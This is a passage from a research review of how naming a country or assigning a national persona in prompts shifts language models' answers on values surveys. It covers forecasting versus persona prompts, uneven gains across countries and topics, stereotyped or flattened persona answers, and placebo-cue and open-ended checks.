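These shares look small partly because a single answer can never close the whole gap when people disagree. For example, if disagreement among respondents accounted for 0.20 of GPT-5.4's starting gap of 0.343, a prompt could close at most 0.143. The forecasting prompt, which reduced the gap by 0.073, would have closed about half of that. The true figure for disagreement may be higher or lower than 0.20.

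The study collected one answer for each combination of model, question, country and wording, for a total of 21,008 answers (101 questions × 13 country-language pairs × 16 model-wording pairs). Without repeated runs, small differences mean little, and Claude's three country prompts are best treated as a tie. The evidence that forecasting beats the persona is stronger for the other models. Forecasting did better in all 13 country-language pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. If the two wordings worked equally well, forecasting would win all 13 by chance about once in 8,000 tries. The pairs share the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. For Claude, forecasting won in 7 of 13 pairs, about what we would expect by chance.

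The language-only column is not strictly comparable with the other columns, because its human answers come from every country where people took the survey in that language. In English, the language-only prompt is the same as the default prompt, so that column shows no gain or loss.

The forecasting prompt moved GPT-5.4's answers further than the persona did (0.261 against 0.193), and a larger share of the movement reduced the gap to people's answers (about 28% against 16%). Claude's answers also moved further with the forecasting prompt than with "I am from" (0.209 against 0.150), but they ended up no closer to people's answers.

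Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that forecasting changes the task. With a persona, the model still gives its own answer, influenced by the country, whereas in a forecast it estimates a fact about other people. Forecasting may also lead the model to choose the most typical answer, which tends to have the smallest gap, while a persona could be any Jordanian, including an unusual one. Every prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which probably made the forecasts worse because it is confusing in a question about someone else's view.

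### Names and other weaker cues

"I am from Kenya" gives the user's nationality without asking the model to do anything with it. A model could ignore the sentence and still be following its instructions, and GPT-5.4 came close to ignoring it. Claude gained as much from this sentence as from a direct request to play someone from the country. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its opinions to a user's nationality.

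Models also differ in how they combine a stated country with the prompt language. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, GPT-5.4 adapted its advice on personal dilemmas to the country the user named, whatever language the user wrote in. When the user also wrote in that country's language, Claude became less individualist and Gemini became more so. An Indian user who states their nationality and also writes in Hindi may therefore get more deferential advice from one model and more individualist advice from another.

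A personal name is an even weaker cue. Rajesh found that its effect was unrelated to the effect of naming the country, so a model that responds well to "Japan" may respond little to a Japanese name. Like a shared language, a name may not identify a single country, since Maria and Mohammed are common in dozens. According to *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models, conclusions also depend on which names researchers choose and how they convey the group, so two studies of the same group can disagree.

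Models can often infer where a user is from but still fail to use that information. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with small clues, such as a French shop or a local phone number format. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. The models named the right country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they used that country's measurement units much less reliably. Adding "I am from [country]" narrowed this gap for every model except Llama. Instructing the models to infer the user's background before answering also narrowed it, and the best models then used the right units about as reliably as they named the country.

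Measurement units, unlike values, have correct answers, so the result may not carry over to survey questions. It does agree with earlier work on cultural knowledge. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models gave noticeably more local responses when the prompt stated the cultural context. They call the difference the "explicit-implicit localization gap". Naming a country is a safer way to get answers that fit it than relying on a language, a name or a passing hint.

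### Large gains for Jordan, small ones for Britain

Jordan gained more from forecasting than any other country with GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. These are the changes in directional alignment for two of the models, with the three Arabic-speaking countries averaged:

| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | 0.114 | 0.088 |
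| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Great Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 for the Arabic-speaking countries (0.121) and India (0.108), and its score stayed positive for its weakest countries. Claude's gains were modest everywhere, at 0.036 for the Arabic-speaking countries and 0.032 for India. Wording could make a large difference for a single country. For Russia, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.012 with the persona wording, about a seventh of its gain with the forecast wording.

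Wedgwood and colleagues point out that the countries with large gains differ from the default in several related ways. People in the Arabic-speaking countries are more religious and have more traditional social attitudes. Indians are more religious and put more weight on work and authority. A rough idea of such a country therefore corrects many answers together. A model that has learned little about Jordan except that its people are devout will probably answer questions about God more accurately, and may do better on family and gender roles too.

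The default answers need fewer corrections for Britain, and a rough idea of British opinion isn't enough to identify which answers to change. When most British respondents already agree with the default, changing the answer usually makes it worse, and Qwen often did this. In the forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States, about a quarter of its answers improved and about 40% got worse. The repeated mistakes were on trust, democracy, corruption and similar subjects.

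The Canadian result may be partly an artefact, because the human answers come only from Canadians who took the survey in French. A model that accurately forecast the whole country's answers could therefore lose points. This explanation does not apply to Britain and the United States, where respondents took the survey in English. Kenyans in the study also took it in English, and since the default prompt is in English too, all of Kenya's gain comes from naming the country.

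Models built for a particular language did no better than the strongest general ones. With the forecasting prompt, the answers of Jais, an Arabic model, moved further from those of Arabic-speaking respondents (−0.022), and YandexGPT gained 0.010 for Russia. Airavata, a Hindi model, gained 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude. These results don't isolate the effect of local training text, because Jais and YandexGPT have about 8 billion parameters each, compared with Qwen's 235 billion.

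### Religion is easy, trust and democracy are hard

All four models improved clearly on religion. On the ten questions about religion and science, forecasting raised directional alignment by 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, and by 0.175 for Gemini. These ten questions account for more than half of Qwen's gain across all 101 (10 × 0.187 = 1.87, out of 101 × 0.034 = 3.43). Without them, Qwen's average gain would fall from 0.034 to about 0.017. They account for about a quarter of GPT-5.4's gain.

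Improvements are even larger on the religiosity axis, which runs from 0 (secular) to 1 (religious). Forecasting brought GPT-5.4 closer to the human average by 0.384, Qwen by 0.360 and Gemini by 0.266. These numbers are larger partly because a single answer can match an average exactly, even when it can't match everyone in it.

Outside religion, the models have different strengths. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.165 on redistribution and the state's responsibility for its citizens, while Claude got slightly worse (−0.037). Gemini stood out with an improvement of 0.256 on whether people put work, growth and order first. GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced national differences on gender equality, but portrayed Argentines and Canadians as too egalitarian and the British as not egalitarian enough. It also portrayed Argentines and Colombians as more optimistic about science and technology than they are.

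The forecasts failed most clearly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found, did not predict the unusually high trust in China, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. Qwen's forecasts were slightly worse than its default answers on trust (−0.022) and on democracy and government (−0.014). Weak results were also common on questions about whether elections are fair and whether officials are held to account for corruption.

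*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) provides a partial check with other countries and mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Pothugunta and Lalor asked ten models to answer for each of ten countries. They estimated each country's typical answers by giving more weight to respondents who agreed with their compatriots. They combined the models' answers in the same way, rounded both sets to the nearest option and counted the matches.

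| Topic | Ethnically diverse countries | Ethnically homogeneous countries |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 40% | 54% |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% |
| Political culture | 24% | 49% |

Religion again ranks highest and political culture near the bottom. The results for corruption and economic values differ from those of Wedgwood and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Pothugunta and Lalor count how often the answers match after the prompt names the country. If the default answers on corruption already matched, naming the country couldn't improve them, so the topic would score well in Pothugunta and Lalor's study and badly in the other. Exact matches are also easier to get on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the respondent believes in God,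 than on a ten-point scale.

### Do models know only the large differences?

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, easily recognised contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions among similar ones. The results for Jordan and Britain fit this conclusion, but the way gains are calculated could produce much the same pattern. A country's gain is its starting gap minus the gap that remains. If a model's forecasts left a gap of 0.30 for every country, a country that started at 0.40 would gain 0.10 and one that started at 0.28 would lose 0.02, even though the forecasts were equally accurate for both.

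Starting close to the default doesn't fully explain a country's loss if the gap that remains is larger than other countries' gaps. This was the case for Finland in the 2024 test by Tao and colleagues. GPT-4o's Finnish persona ended up much further from Finland than the average persona did from its own country, so the model represented Finns less accurately than most other people.

The Hofstede scores that Luther and Brown collected fit this explanation for one model. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer as an American, its total distance from the United States rose from 52 to 98 points. GPT-5's hardly changed, going from 87 to 83. Because the constants are unpublished, it's uncertain whether DeepSeek really moved away from Americans. But whatever the constants are, its American persona must have been at least 46 points from its default answers, a large change for a model that already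 looked American. France fits the explanation less well. DeepSeek started much further from France, at 153 points, and its French persona still increased the distance to 209.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, the newest of which was Qwen-3.5-27B, on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a host deciding whether to open a gift at once. They compared the models' advice with published descriptions of local customs. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points.

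The researchers also recorded each model's internal state, the numbers it computes just before it starts to answer, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed this state least in all three models. The more a country's name changed it, the more the advice improved, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. The correlations remained at 0.40 to 0.59 without the English-speaking countries, so the pattern doesn't depend on them alone. This is good evidence that countries far from the default gain most. It is weaker evidence about losses, because the English-speaking countries still gained, only less. The advice was also about gift customs, so the results may not apply to answers to a values survey.

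The explanation is harder to test on topics. GPT-5.4 missed the high trust in Chinese institutions even though it is a large difference, so size alone doesn't ensure that a model will capture a difference. Wedgwood and colleagues would add that the difference must be "socially legible", or easy to recognise, as religion is. But they don't measure legibility separately, so a topic could be called legible just because the models did well on it. Counting how often people write about Jordanian piety or Chinese trust in government would be a fairer test. Trust can also change with the government, so a model might describe a different year from the survey's.

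### Models newer than these four

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, from September 2026, tests a later model from each of the same four developers. The prompt is a kind of forecast. It describes adults living in a country and asks the model to estimate what share of them would choose each option. For the comparison without a country, it asks about "a population of adults". These are the average distances from 40 countries on a cultural map with its own scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre:

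| | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

The reductions are far larger than the 6–21% that Wedgwood and colleagues found for forecasts, but much of the difference must come from the method. The map uses ten questions on which countries are known to differ, several of them about religion and sexual morality. It compares country averages, which can be the same however much people within a country disagree. A model that estimates the share of people who give each answer also doesn't have to settle on one answer. Adding the year of the survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

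Losses for countries near the models' default answers look less serious in this study. Naming the United States moved Gemini's answers by only 0.08 units, GPT-5.5's by 0.10 and Qwen's by 0.11, so their distance from the real United States can't have grown by more than that. The average gain was over 0.30. However, the study's 40 countries don't include Finland, Switzerland, Luxembourg or Andorra, where GPT-4o did worst, so it can't show whether newer models still do badly there.

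The largest errors were for Thailand (0.40 on average), South Korea (0.35), Japan (0.34), Taiwan (0.31) and Egypt (0.30). Egypt's large error is surprising, given its large gains in the other study. But its position on this map excludes the questions about the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality, because the surveys have too few Egyptian answers to them. The question about God is one of those on which naming a country helps most.

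The errors in East and Southeast Asia are a bigger problem for the idea that models miss only fine differences. When the prompt named Taiwan, Qwen's answers moved only 0.05 units from those for an unnamed population and were still 0.32 units from the survey. The answers for the unnamed population must therefore have been more than 0.25 units from the survey, so the model missed a sizeable difference. The results of Wedgwood and colleagues may have looked tidier because China was the only country from the region in their study.

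A shortage of text is an unlikely cause, since most of these countries have official languages with plenty of material online. People also write a lot about Japan, yet in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the models' advice for Japan followed an old stereotype more than recent survey answers. Wide discussion of a difference therefore helps a model only if what people write about it is still true.

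## When does a national persona become a stereotype?

A national persona becomes a stereotype when its answers reflect a common idea of a nation more than they reflect its people. Three faults can cause this, and researchers need different evidence to detect each one.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clichéd content | The reply relies on stock images of the nation | They read the replies, or compare them with what members of the group and outsiders write |
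| Overshoot | The answers shift in the right direction but too far | They compare the gap between two personas with the gap between the two populations |
| Flattening | The answers for one nation are too much alike | They compare the spread of many persona answers with the spread among real respondents |

A persona can have one of these faults and still score well on the usual measures. A model that always gave the average Jordanian answer would match Jordan perfectly on the cultural map, even though Jordanians disagree about many things.

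### Clichéd replies

The clearest examples come from *LLMs and Cultural Values*. One VSM question asks respondents to think of an ideal job. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described a job running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with an occasional stop for craft beer. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed these replies while processing the answers but did not count them, so it is unclear how common they are. Such clichés are also not visible in the scores, because the researchers analysed only the number that the model chose.

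Readers need a definition of a stereotype to judge whether a reply contains one. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), which tests whether models can detect stereotypes, defines a stereotype as a conventional idea of what a kind of person is like, often malicious and possibly very inaccurate. In its sample prompt for the Netherlands, "girls like pink" counts as a stereotype and "boys like pink" does not, because only the belief about girls is common there. The definition doesn't require the idea to be false, so the bicycle tour is still a cliché even though plenty of Dutch people cycle.

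Clichés are easier to spot when a model explains its answer. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), models with nationality personas had to name an emotion and give a reason for it. A small Llama 3.2 model predicted that "heated discussions" would be common in India because of cultural and family expectations. It associated China with harmony and the United States with individual concerns, which resembles the textbook contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures. Asseri and Asseri cite an earlier study by Durmus and colleagues (2023) as evidence that answers given for a group can reproduce stereotypes.

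Questions about everyday life produce similar errors. In *BLEnD* (2024), a model answering in Indonesian named nasi goreng (fried rice) as the most popular food made from wheat. It also gave ketupat, a dish common at Muslim festivals, as the usual food at Easter. Both dishes are Indonesian, but both answers are wrong, and the Easter answer may misrepresent Indonesia's Christians.

Personas can also reflect disputes between countries. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024), American personas were least positive about Russia, Russian personas about Ukraine, and Indian personas about Pakistan. Some of these views may match public opinion, so the result alone doesn't show that the personas were wrong.

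Survey data can show when a popular idea of a country is wrong. Only 25% of Japanese respondents put hard work among the five most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share of the 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. When prompted in Japanese with no nationality given, the models chose hard work 51% of the time, about the same as their average for all countries. When asked for a Japanese person's perspective, they chose it 72% of the time in Japanese and 73% in English. Naming the country moved the answers about 20 points further from the survey result, probably because the models associate Japan with hard work.

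The survey shows that this idea of Japan is wrong, but not whether it comes from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson designed a test for this in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered from the perspective of each group. If a model's answers are closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers, it is reproducing an outsider's view.

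This happened often for some groups. When asking what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the researchers made 24 comparisons per group, applying six similarity measures to each of the four models. The replies were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

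Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. The study didn't cover nationalities, and newer models have replaced the four it tested. The same reasoning could still apply to countries, since a Japanese author writing for Japanese readers has little reason to mention being Japanese.

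### When the difference is too large

Language models can exaggerate a real difference between populations, as their answers about good manners show. In the WVS, about half of American respondents include manners among the most important qualities for children, and nearly all Egyptians do. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models included manners in 24% of their answers for the United States and 87% of those for Arab countries. The survey gap is at most about 50 percentage points, while the models' gap is 63, even though the models' figures were too low for both populations.

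Asseri and Asseri provide more detailed figures for Saudi Arabia and the United States. They gave JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, 12 matched personas per country. One persona named only the country, and the others added a gender, an age group or both. They converted the probabilities into an expected answer:

E = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

If JEV gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected answer is 1.7. The six Hofstede dimensions were calculated from these expected answers, and the American scores were then subtracted from the Saudi ones to remove the unknown constants. The table compares the results in English with Hofstede's scores and with differences based on another Saudi profile published by Almutairi and colleagues in 2021.

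| Saudi minus American score | Hofstede | Almutairi and colleagues | JEV, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +32 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −43 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | −19 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +18 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | +1 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −54 | −43.2 |

Compared with Hofstede's scores, JEV overshot on indulgence, by a factor of nearly three, and slightly on individualism. It fell short on power distance and uncertainty avoidance, and moved the wrong way on long-term orientation and masculinity.

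The share and the discrepancy, the two measures introduced earlier, combine these six results in different ways. A third measure, the cosine, compares only the directions of JEV's arrow **m** and Hofstede's arrow **h**:

cosine = (**m** · **h**) / (|**m**| × |**h**|)

A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. JEV's was 0.82 in English, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. Its arrow was 100.3 points long and Hofstede's was 94.3, so

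share = 0.82 × 100.3 / 94.3 = 0.87

discrepancy = √((1 − 0.87)² + 0.61²) = 0.62

JEV moved 87% of the way in the right direction, but it also moved a long way sideways. The 0.61 is the length of that sideways movement, at right angles to Hofstede's arrow, as a fraction of that arrow's length.

The two dimensions on which JEV overshot account for only 23% of the total squared error across the six dimensions. The two on which it moved the wrong way account for 57%, and the two on which it fell short account for 20%.

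Overshoot can raise a model's share while making the model less accurate. If JEV had matched Hofstede's differences exactly on indulgence and individualism, its share would have fallen from 87% to 77%, but its discrepancy would have improved from 62% to 55%. Similarly, when Asseri and Asseri compared eight ways of phrasing the request, the version with the highest English share (107%) also had the largest discrepancy (74%).

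The reversal on long-term orientation comes mainly from two questions. On a five-point scale, JEV's Saudi personas scored 0.48 points higher than its American ones on the importance of doing a service to a friend and 0.77 points higher on pride in their country. Hofstede's formula counts both towards short-term orientation. A familiar picture of Saudis as loyal friends and proud patriots is enough to produce the reversal, whether or not that picture is accurate.

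In Arabic, where JEV's share was only 62%, the gap in individualism shrank to 54 points, so JEV no longer exaggerated it. To find out why the share fell, Asseri and Asseri combined persona instructions in one language with questions in the other, using a differently worded request that gave higher shares overall. With English questions, the share was 104% when the instructions were in English and 97% when they were in Arabic. With Arabic questions, it was 72% and 70% respectively. So the language of the questions mattered far more than the language of the instructions. For example, in English, the personas differed on whether employees should ever break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic they gave nearly the same answer. There is only one official Arabic translation of the questions, so the cause could be the language or the translator's choices.

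Whether JEV overshot also depends on which Saudi profile it is compared with. Hofstede's Saudi indulgence score is 52, while Almutairi and colleagues put it at 14. Against their profile, JEV's 43-point shift on indulgence is too small rather than too large, and its biggest exaggeration is on individualism. The share rises to 104% and the discrepancy to 69%. Some of Hofstede's figures are extensions or estimates, and because his scores are widely published, a model may have learned them directly. Abels and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Inglehart–Welzel map. The reversal on long-term orientation is more secure than the overshoot, because JEV's difference has the wrong sign against both Saudi profiles and in all eight versions of the request.

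Models appear to understate differences between countries more often than they exaggerate them. On the ten World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable, from fare dodging to euthanasia, the gap between the highest and lowest country averages was generally a quarter to half as large for the models as for people.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Wang and colleagues tested for flattening by collecting 100 free-text answers from each group of people and 100 from each model playing that group. They measured how many unusual words and word pairs each answer contained, and how far apart the answers were in meaning. They also sorted the answers into five categories, for example by political ideology. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group, model and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five categories.

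The loss also shows in the text. The models often described non-binary life as a struggle to get others to use the right pronouns. The human participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they", and someone who wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because the usual training measure, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts express one view and 40% another. The average penalty is

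−(0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p))

where p is the model's probability for the majority view. The penalty is 0.67 when p is 0.60 and 1.85 when p is 0.99, so this training should discourage a model from ignoring the minority. But it can't restore views that seldom appear in the text, and later training to make the model a safe assistant may narrow the range further. The researchers themselves suspect that this later training made the two GPT models especially flat.

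Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did, but only because its text had become nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Flattening persists in 2026 models. Abels and colleagues measured it in the twelve models they tested, using

normalised variance = variance of the answers / largest variance the scale allows

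Normalised variance is the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows, which occurs when half the answers are at each end. On a scale from 1 to 10, that maximum is 20.25. If half the people in a country answer 3 and half answer 7, the variance is 4 and the normalised variance is about 0.20. A persona that always answers 5 has the same average but a normalised variance of 0. When the prompt named only a country, the models' answers varied far less than those of real respondents. The researchers used the probabilities of all the options, so this result isn't simply due to a model having to choose one answer.

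Higher randomness can also distort the average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 on a five-point scale probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Its average answer is 1.4. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 shifts probability from 1 to the higher answers, which raises the average to 2.1 and would make a country with strong views start to look moderate.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports a similar loss of variation for well-being, although the models largely preserved its socioeconomic structure. A model can reproduce differences between social groups and still make people too similar. Better local knowledge may even worsen this problem. Veselovsky and colleagues found a trade-off between how accurately models adapt their answers to a culture and how varied those answers are.

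Models can produce more variety when the prompt supplies it. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, described imaginary people by their religiosity, trust, national pride and seven other characteristics. They had GPT-OSS-20B write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. The personas' answers covered a much larger area of the cultural map than the country averages do, partly because the researchers included every combination, however rare among real people. The result shows that the model can express very different values, but not that it can accurately estimate how common they are in any country. The researchers let the model assign where these people lived, and it placed a disproportionate number in North America and Europe.

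### Is a national average a fair target?

A persona that perfectly matched its country's average would still misrepresent many of the people who live there. For example, if a secular Jordanian mentions their nationality, a model that adapts to it may assume they are devout. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses answers from 50,116 people in the European Social Survey to separate the role of nationality from that of other social characteristics.

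Researchers who use averages often acknowledge the problem. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté call treating a country as a culture "a gross simplification", but consider it useful for finding broad patterns. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told models to answer as "an average human being" with a particular job, but state that they don't believe such a person exists.

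Some measures can give a stereotype a better score than a real person. In the earlier example of a country where 60% of people call religion very important, a persona that always gives this answer has a gap of 0.20 on the distance measure of Wedgwood and colleagues. A real citizen chosen at random would average 0.28. The persona scores better because it never expresses a minority view.

Training models to match surveys could make matters worse. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Adilazuarda and colleagues that training on World Values Survey data can make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and weaken its factual knowledge.

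Averages can be defended when the question is about a population. A charity planning a campaign in Jordan may need to know what most Jordanians think, and an accurate answer doesn't erase the minority as long as nobody applies it to every Jordanian. The forecasting prompt that Wedgwood and colleagues tested suits this purpose better than a persona, especially if the model also reports how opinion is divided.

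The reply is convincing for forecasts, but it doesn't justify using a national average to tailor advice to one person. Wang and colleagues also think the purpose matters. They are most concerned about questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America, because only members of the group can answer from experience. They see less harm in labelling tasks, where they found little misportrayal. If the aim is to collect varied ideas, they recommend avoiding demographic personas. In their tests, prompts based on hobbies, pets or star signs produced at least as much variety.

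Personas that name a smaller group may represent minorities better, but they can also be stereotypes. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) divides a country's WVS respondents into subgroups and tests personas such as "Chinese, Buddhist". In the study by Asseri and Asseri, female Saudi personas scored 20 points lower on indulgence than male ones, while female and male American personas differed by less than 2. Older Saudi personas scored 88 points lower on masculinity than young ones, a bigger gap than JEV produced between Saudis and Americans on any dimension. Asseri and Asseri call these contrasts stereotyped, but they had no survey scores for the same subgroups, so it is unclear how much JEV exaggerated them.

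## Do the gains hold outside questionnaires?

The gains hold only partly outside questionnaires. Telling 2026 models to take a culture's perspective brought their questionnaire answers closer to those of people there, but didn't reliably help on questions about concrete situations. In personal advice, naming the user's country made the replies less individualist, though they still leaned towards the individual. Some of the change a prompt causes is unrelated to culture, so researchers have to rule that out first.

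### Countries, dishes and house numbers

Adding the word "Morocco" to a prompt may change a model's answer because the model has learned something about Moroccans, or only because the prompt is different. To separate these explanations, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, gave models both cultural cues and placebo cues that should make no difference.

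The cultural cues were countries, personal names, dishes and words for relatives. The placebos were diseases, hobbies, programming languages, planets and house numbers. Each of these nine kinds had 30 examples, each in five wordings. The researchers combined them with 50 questions from each of four existing tests, which made 270,000 English prompts per model. Answers should depend on culture in the tests of etiquette and culturally aware inference, but not in the tests of science and everyday morality.

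For each question and kind of cue, they counted how often the model chose each option across the five wordings. They then calculated the variance of these counts across the 30 cues and averaged it over the options. Suppose a model has to say whether some behaviour is acceptable. If it says yes in all five wordings for 15 countries and in none for the other 15, the variance is 6.25. If every country gets the same count, the variance is 0. A model that answered yes or no at random, with equal probability for each prompt, would score about 1.25, so a score above zero doesn't show that the model responded to culture.

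Answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebo cues, such as a programming language, as with cultural ones. Adding a country or a dish to the prompt changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 science answers. "India" changed seven and "biryani" changed 14, although both suggest India. One moral question described someone who admired a neighbour's prized roses and picked them. Llama called the sentence grammatically correct and therefore acceptable when the prompt said the person answering was learning Groovy, but condemned the act when the language was Java.

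Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as expected. Its answers varied more on the moral questions, but they varied most on dilemmas that cultures might well resolve differently. In the published paper, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts to models that arbitrary cues can easily sway, which is a narrower conclusion than the preprint's.

The placebo result is a serious problem for studies that measure only how far answers move, but a weaker objection to gains in the right direction. Random changes are unlikely to bring GPT-4o's answers as close to Jordan's as the persona prompt did in the study by Tao and colleagues. Also, none of Mukherjee's four tests is a values survey. A closer check would be to ask a model the WVS questions with a house number in place of a country, and measure how often its answers move towards a real population's by chance.

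Some later work examines related questions with newer models. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested placebos on GPT-4o and Claude, using demographic traits instead of countries. The traits changed the models' ratings more systematically than the placebos did, but some placebos caused larger shifts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in the prompt sometimes led models to behave immorally. Nguyen and Ahmad's wording tests in May 2026 also found large shifts without any cultural cue. Tests of newer models therefore still need a control of this kind, even if GPT-4 did fairly well without one.

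A model may also do poorly because the task is hard, not because the model is biased. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that producing a culturally fitting answer is harder than telling answers apart. They reverse the usual task and have the model tell answers apart.

### Forced choices and free answers

Most of the studies described so far make the model pick an option, which few real users do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects results on the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis and a social one. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's options. Without that constraint, the models gave substantively different answers. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it phrased the statement,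 and changed again when the models could reply in their own words.

A persona prompt could therefore bring a model's forced choices closer to a country's without doing the same for its open-ended answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell similarly argue that evaluations of cultural alignment are unreliable.

Some evidence points the other way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that alignment scores remained highly correlated when it varied its prompts. That suggests a fairly stable ranking, but it is weak evidence about free answers if every version of the prompt offers fixed options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the Political Compass Test because earlier work by Rozado found that models lean the same way on different political tests. But it does not extend its conclusions beyond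 the test to unconstrained political reasoning.

Röttger and colleagues studied political opinions, not national personas, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. Rystrøm and colleagues avoided fixed answer options by having models invent interviews, but they tested prompt language without naming a country. A better test of the two fixes would compare the same models' questionnaire and open-ended answers, with and without a country in the prompt.

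### From questionnaires to situations

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each filled in the VSM and a 21-item questionnaire on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Together they also wrote 6,402 answers to questions about concrete situations, choosing only questions they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to draw different answers in different cultures.

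For every situation, participants ranked the values behind their answer, once for themselves and once for their community as they saw it. One question was whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. A Singaporean participant wrote that, by the community's standards, people should stay humble about their successes, but personally thought that nobody should ever be forced into the background.

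Yao and colleagues gave the same tasks to nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, and to several regional ones. They used three instructions:

- The default instruction asked for the model's own judgement, with no culture or persona.
- Cultural role-play asked for values and norms widely shared in the country today, and told the model to avoid stereotypes.
- Demographic role-play described one anonymous participant from the country and asked for that person's own view.

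To compare situated answers, they turned each ranking into weights. The top value counts 2 and each other selected value counts 1, and these are divided by their total so that the weights add up to 1. If someone puts harmony first and also selects modesty and achievement, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. They compared people's average weights with a model's using the Wasserstein distance introduced earlier, counting a move between similar values as shorter than one between unrelated values.

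Both kinds of role-play brought the general-purpose models' answers closer to people's on the questionnaires, but neither did so consistently on the situated questions. This is the most direct evidence that the gains may not hold outside questionnaires, and it comes from recent models.

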